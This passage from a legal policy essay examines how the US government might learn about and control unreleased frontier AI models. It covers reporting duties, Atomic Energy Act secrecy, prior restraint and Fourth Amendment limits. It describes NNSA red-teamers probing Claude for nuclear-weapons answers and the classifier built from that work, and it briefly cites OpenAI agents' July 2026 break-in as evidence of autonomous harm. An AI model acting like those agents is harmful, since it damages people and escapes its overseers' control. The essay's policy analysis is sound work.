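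The Defense Production Act, which the 2023 reporting order relied on, is a better fit for notice because it lets officials demand information. Mark and Scher think another such order would carry too much legal risk. Bullock and colleagues found the main objections weak, but conceded that a permanent reporting duty was unusual because officials had mostly used the power for one-off industry surveys. The power was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini, writing about a 2026 order, says the President still has authority to demand such information.

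That order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, created a voluntary scheme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to selected partners. The FDA also has 30 days to review a new drug study, but AI developers can decline to take part in this scheme, and a developer that never releases its model has no release date from which to count the 30 days.

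According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order bars reading the scheme as authorizing mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes federal policy as continuing to shift from AI safety towards security threats such as cyberattacks. Officials may therefore ask little about automated AI research even when they see a model.

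Export controls could indirectly lead a developer to tell the government about a private model. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini thinks covered frontier models are strong candidates for control. If the Commerce Department controlled a model's weights, the developer might need a licence before some of its foreign engineers could work with them. Officials would learn from the application that the model existed, but only because the developer employed foreign nationals.

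### Can an AI model be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some models. If a chatbot trained only on public documents explained how to build a nuclear weapon, the explanation could still be Restricted Data under the government's argument in the *Progressive* case that combining public facts can create a secret.

They distinguish between models by who controls them. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers are secret. If it publishes the weights, anybody can run the model without the filter. The weights, or whichever part of them holds the nuclear information, might then be secret from the moment training put the information there. This is a plausible reading of a broad statute, but the only court ruling that supports it is one trial judge's preliminary order.

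A tester who asks a model for a bomb design can't tell whether the answer is right without classified knowledge, and if it is right, sending it to colleagues might be an unlawful disclosure. Zhang and Henderson also point out that the judge in 1979 seemed to infer the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the information. If courts followed that approach, a company's own published warnings about nuclear risk could count against it, which would give companies a reason to test less or say less about the results.

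Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for testing, since private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer whose model they suspected. But they would need some reason to suspect it, and nothing in the Act requires a developer to disclose such a model. The 180-day duty to report nuclear inventions might apply if an in-house model produced a new way to enrich uranium, but the company would have to report only the invention, not the model's other abilities.

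The argument also threatens state laws. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may already exclude state rules on nuclear information, because the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving them. A court that agreed might strike down the nuclear part of a state AI law but keep its rules on biology and cyberattacks. But the Supreme Court has not always read federal nuclear law so broadly. In 1984 it let a jury punish a plutonium company under Oklahoma law for contaminating Karen Silkwood, one of its workers, even though the federal government controls nuclear safety.

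### Testing models with the Department of Energy

Anthropic has partly solved the testers' problem. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the early tests and noted that a presidential memorandum had just directed the department to test AI in classified settings.

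Anthropic reports that NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave the company a list of warning signs that people without access to the underlying secrets could use. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a second AI system that flags worrying conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

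In a test on hundreds of invented prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Judging from those figures, about 73% of the prompts were harmful, whereas almost no real conversations are. In real use it raised false alarms, including on people discussing news from the Middle East, but reviewing several flagged conversations together cleared those up.

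Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the safeguard security theatre. She argues that a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. That is a fair point about leaked documents, but it doesn't address Zhang and Henderson's worry that a model could work out secrets from public material.

The partnership shows that officials can test a private model without revealing the answers. But they test only the models the company brings them, so the partnership does not replace a duty to notify.

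### Could Congress classify AI research at birth?

Mark and Scher examine a law that would treat dangerous AI research as the Atomic Energy Act treats weapons data. They support the idea, but their own argument shows how hard it would be to defend:

1. Research papers are speech, and so, probably, are the algorithms that researchers write and discuss.
2. A law that stops people from publishing speech is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.
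3. The government can overcome that presumption only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. A secrecy law for AI research would therefore survive only where the government had hard evidence of such harm.

Few lawyers would dispute that a research paper is speech, though Mark and Scher think courts might protect a company's research less than a university's. Whether computer code is speech is less settled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A trial judge held that his code was speech. An appeals panel distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine. The case ended without a binding precedent.

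Mark and Scher treat training algorithms as protected because engineers write, read and argue about them. They treat weights as unprotected because people don't discuss individual parameters, and the numbers serve as instructions to a computer.

The opposing view is that a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can separate its working parts from its expressive ones. Another federal appeals court reasoned in 2001 that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is a form of scientific communication. The comparison with a novel is imperfect, though, because an author chose every word of the novel, while a training process set the weights.

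This dispute matters a great deal for a ban on publishing weights but much less for in-house use, because a company that runs a model on its own servers isn't publishing the weights.

Mark and Scher note that classifying information as secret does little until the government enforces it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, but the government still had to ask a court to stop newspapers from printing them. The demanding test of harm for this kind of prior restraint comes from Justice Stewart's opinion in that case.

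The requirement of direct and immediate harm is the biggest obstacle. In 2025 Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power, whereas everyone knew what a nuclear bomb could do. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence that models can cause harm on their own, but that harm came from running a model rather than reading a paper. Somebody who reads about a better training method still has to obtain the chips, train the model and misuse it. Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article even though its readers would also have had to do much more before they could cause harm. The government's best case would probably be a paper that let anyone remove the safeguards from a widely available model with detailed knowledge of biological weapons.

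Supporters of secrecy might also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving disputes. The government didn't have to prove an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend licences for releasing models, which would face a less demanding test. The case would help a secrecy law less, because the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently about those groups.

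The nuclear precedent also fits AI badly in practice. The 1946 Act largely continued wartime secrecy, whereas AI researchers have published openly for decades. Companies already hide their most valuable methods from competitors, so a secrecy law would change the behaviour of academics more than that of the companies whose in-house models worry METR.

### Would confidential notice survive in court?

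A duty to notify requires a company to disclose information but leaves it free to publish what it likes, so the government doesn't have to prove the grave harm that a prior restraint requires. Developers would probably still object that the duty compels speech, threatens trade secrets and amounts to a search without a warrant.

**Compelled speech.** *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts judge laws requiring public disclosure by one of three tests. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what somebody must say. Under a middle test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest without going further than necessary. Under the most lenient test, known as *Zauderer*, a required statement must be factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, and must reasonably relate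 to a substantial public interest. Courts have used *Zauderer* to uphold requirements such as origin labels on meat, but they have refused to apply it to some cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

The most relevant recent ruling concerns California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He applied the middle test, treating the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. But he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on the First Amendment. A brief filed in July in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urged the appeals court to use the lenient test. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

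Bernal's reasoning supports a notice rule less than it first appears to. Customers can't buy a model that a company keeps in-house, so a report about it is hard to describe as commercial speech. Defenders of a notice rule would need to argue instead that the report goes only to officials.

Courts disagree about how much it helps a reporting rule survive a First Amendment challenge if the reports go only to the government. In 2011 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a fund manager's claim that reporting its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission was compelled speech, partly because the report went to the regulator. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California blocked a state law requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children. The state had promised to keep those assessments confidential, but the judges held that the First Amendment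 still applied. They objected that the law made companies give opinions about what content might harm a child.

Congress could reduce the legal risk by asking for facts: the date a model will start work, how much computing its training used, which systems it can change, and the results of tests the company has already run. A demand for the company's opinion on whether the model might cause a catastrophe would be easier to challenge in court. California's SB 53 falls in between, because it requires summaries of whatever risk assessments the company has made.

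**Trade secrets.** *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how xAI also argued that AB 2013 took its trade secrets without compensation. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough.

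Confidentiality helps the government much more on this point. In a 1984 case about pesticide data that Monsanto had given the EPA, the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed data after promising to keep them secret. Collecting the data was not the problem. An AI law could promise secrecy and exempt the notices from public records requests. But the notices could still be stolen, and a file describing every leading company's unreleased models would attract spies. That is a good reason to keep the notice short and leave the technical detail on the company's premises.

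Courts give the government broad power to demand reports from companies without a warrant. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an order. The demand had to be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and of some relevance to its work. In 1974 the Court also let the Treasury require banks to report large cash transactions.

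Inspectors who want to enter a building face stricter rules. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but it makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. It upheld warrantless searches of a gun dealer's locked storeroom by federal agents in 1972 and of a Brooklyn car junkyard by police in 1987. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Lower courts have added others, and at least one appeals court has treated drug manufacturing as closely regulated.

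AI developers would have a strong argument that their industry doesn't qualify, since it has few federal rules and no long history of inspection. The government would reply that frontier AI, unlike hotels, might be inherently dangerous to the public. It may not need to win this argument, because under the 1978 ruling inspectors can get a warrant by showing that they chose a site under a neutral plan, without suspecting the owner of anything. Getting a judge's approval before an unannounced visit would be a small burden if inspectors already know which sites to visit.

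Paperwork could delay a notice rule more than the Constitution would. Federal agencies generally need the White House budget office's approval before putting the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The approval steps that Mark and Scher list add up to 268 days (they give 208, which leaves out the budget office's final review). This requirement can apply even to an industry with only five to ten leading companies, because the budget office presumes that a demand on most of an industry reaches ten. An agency that had to repeat the process whenever it changed its questions would soon be asking about outdated technology, so Congress would need to write an exemption.

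### What each rule would give the government

| | Secrecy rule | Notice rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the company must do | Keep certain research from people without clearance | Tell officials before specified work starts |
| What officials learn | Little, unless somebody asks permission or breaks the rule | Which models are in use, what they can change, and from when |
| What officials can stop | Publication | Nothing, unless the law also lets them object |
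| What the government must show in court | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Much less, at least for facts given in confidence |

A secrecy rule could slow the spread of a dangerous method to other companies and countries, which a notice rule can't do. But a company could obey the secrecy rule and still run the method in its own data centre every day. Secrecy would probably also discourage whistleblowers, because an engineer could go to prison for describing classified research.

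A secrecy rule would also need something like notice to work. To persuade a judge that publishing a paper would cause immediate harm, officials would have to know what models built with its method can do, and the company usually has the best evidence of that.
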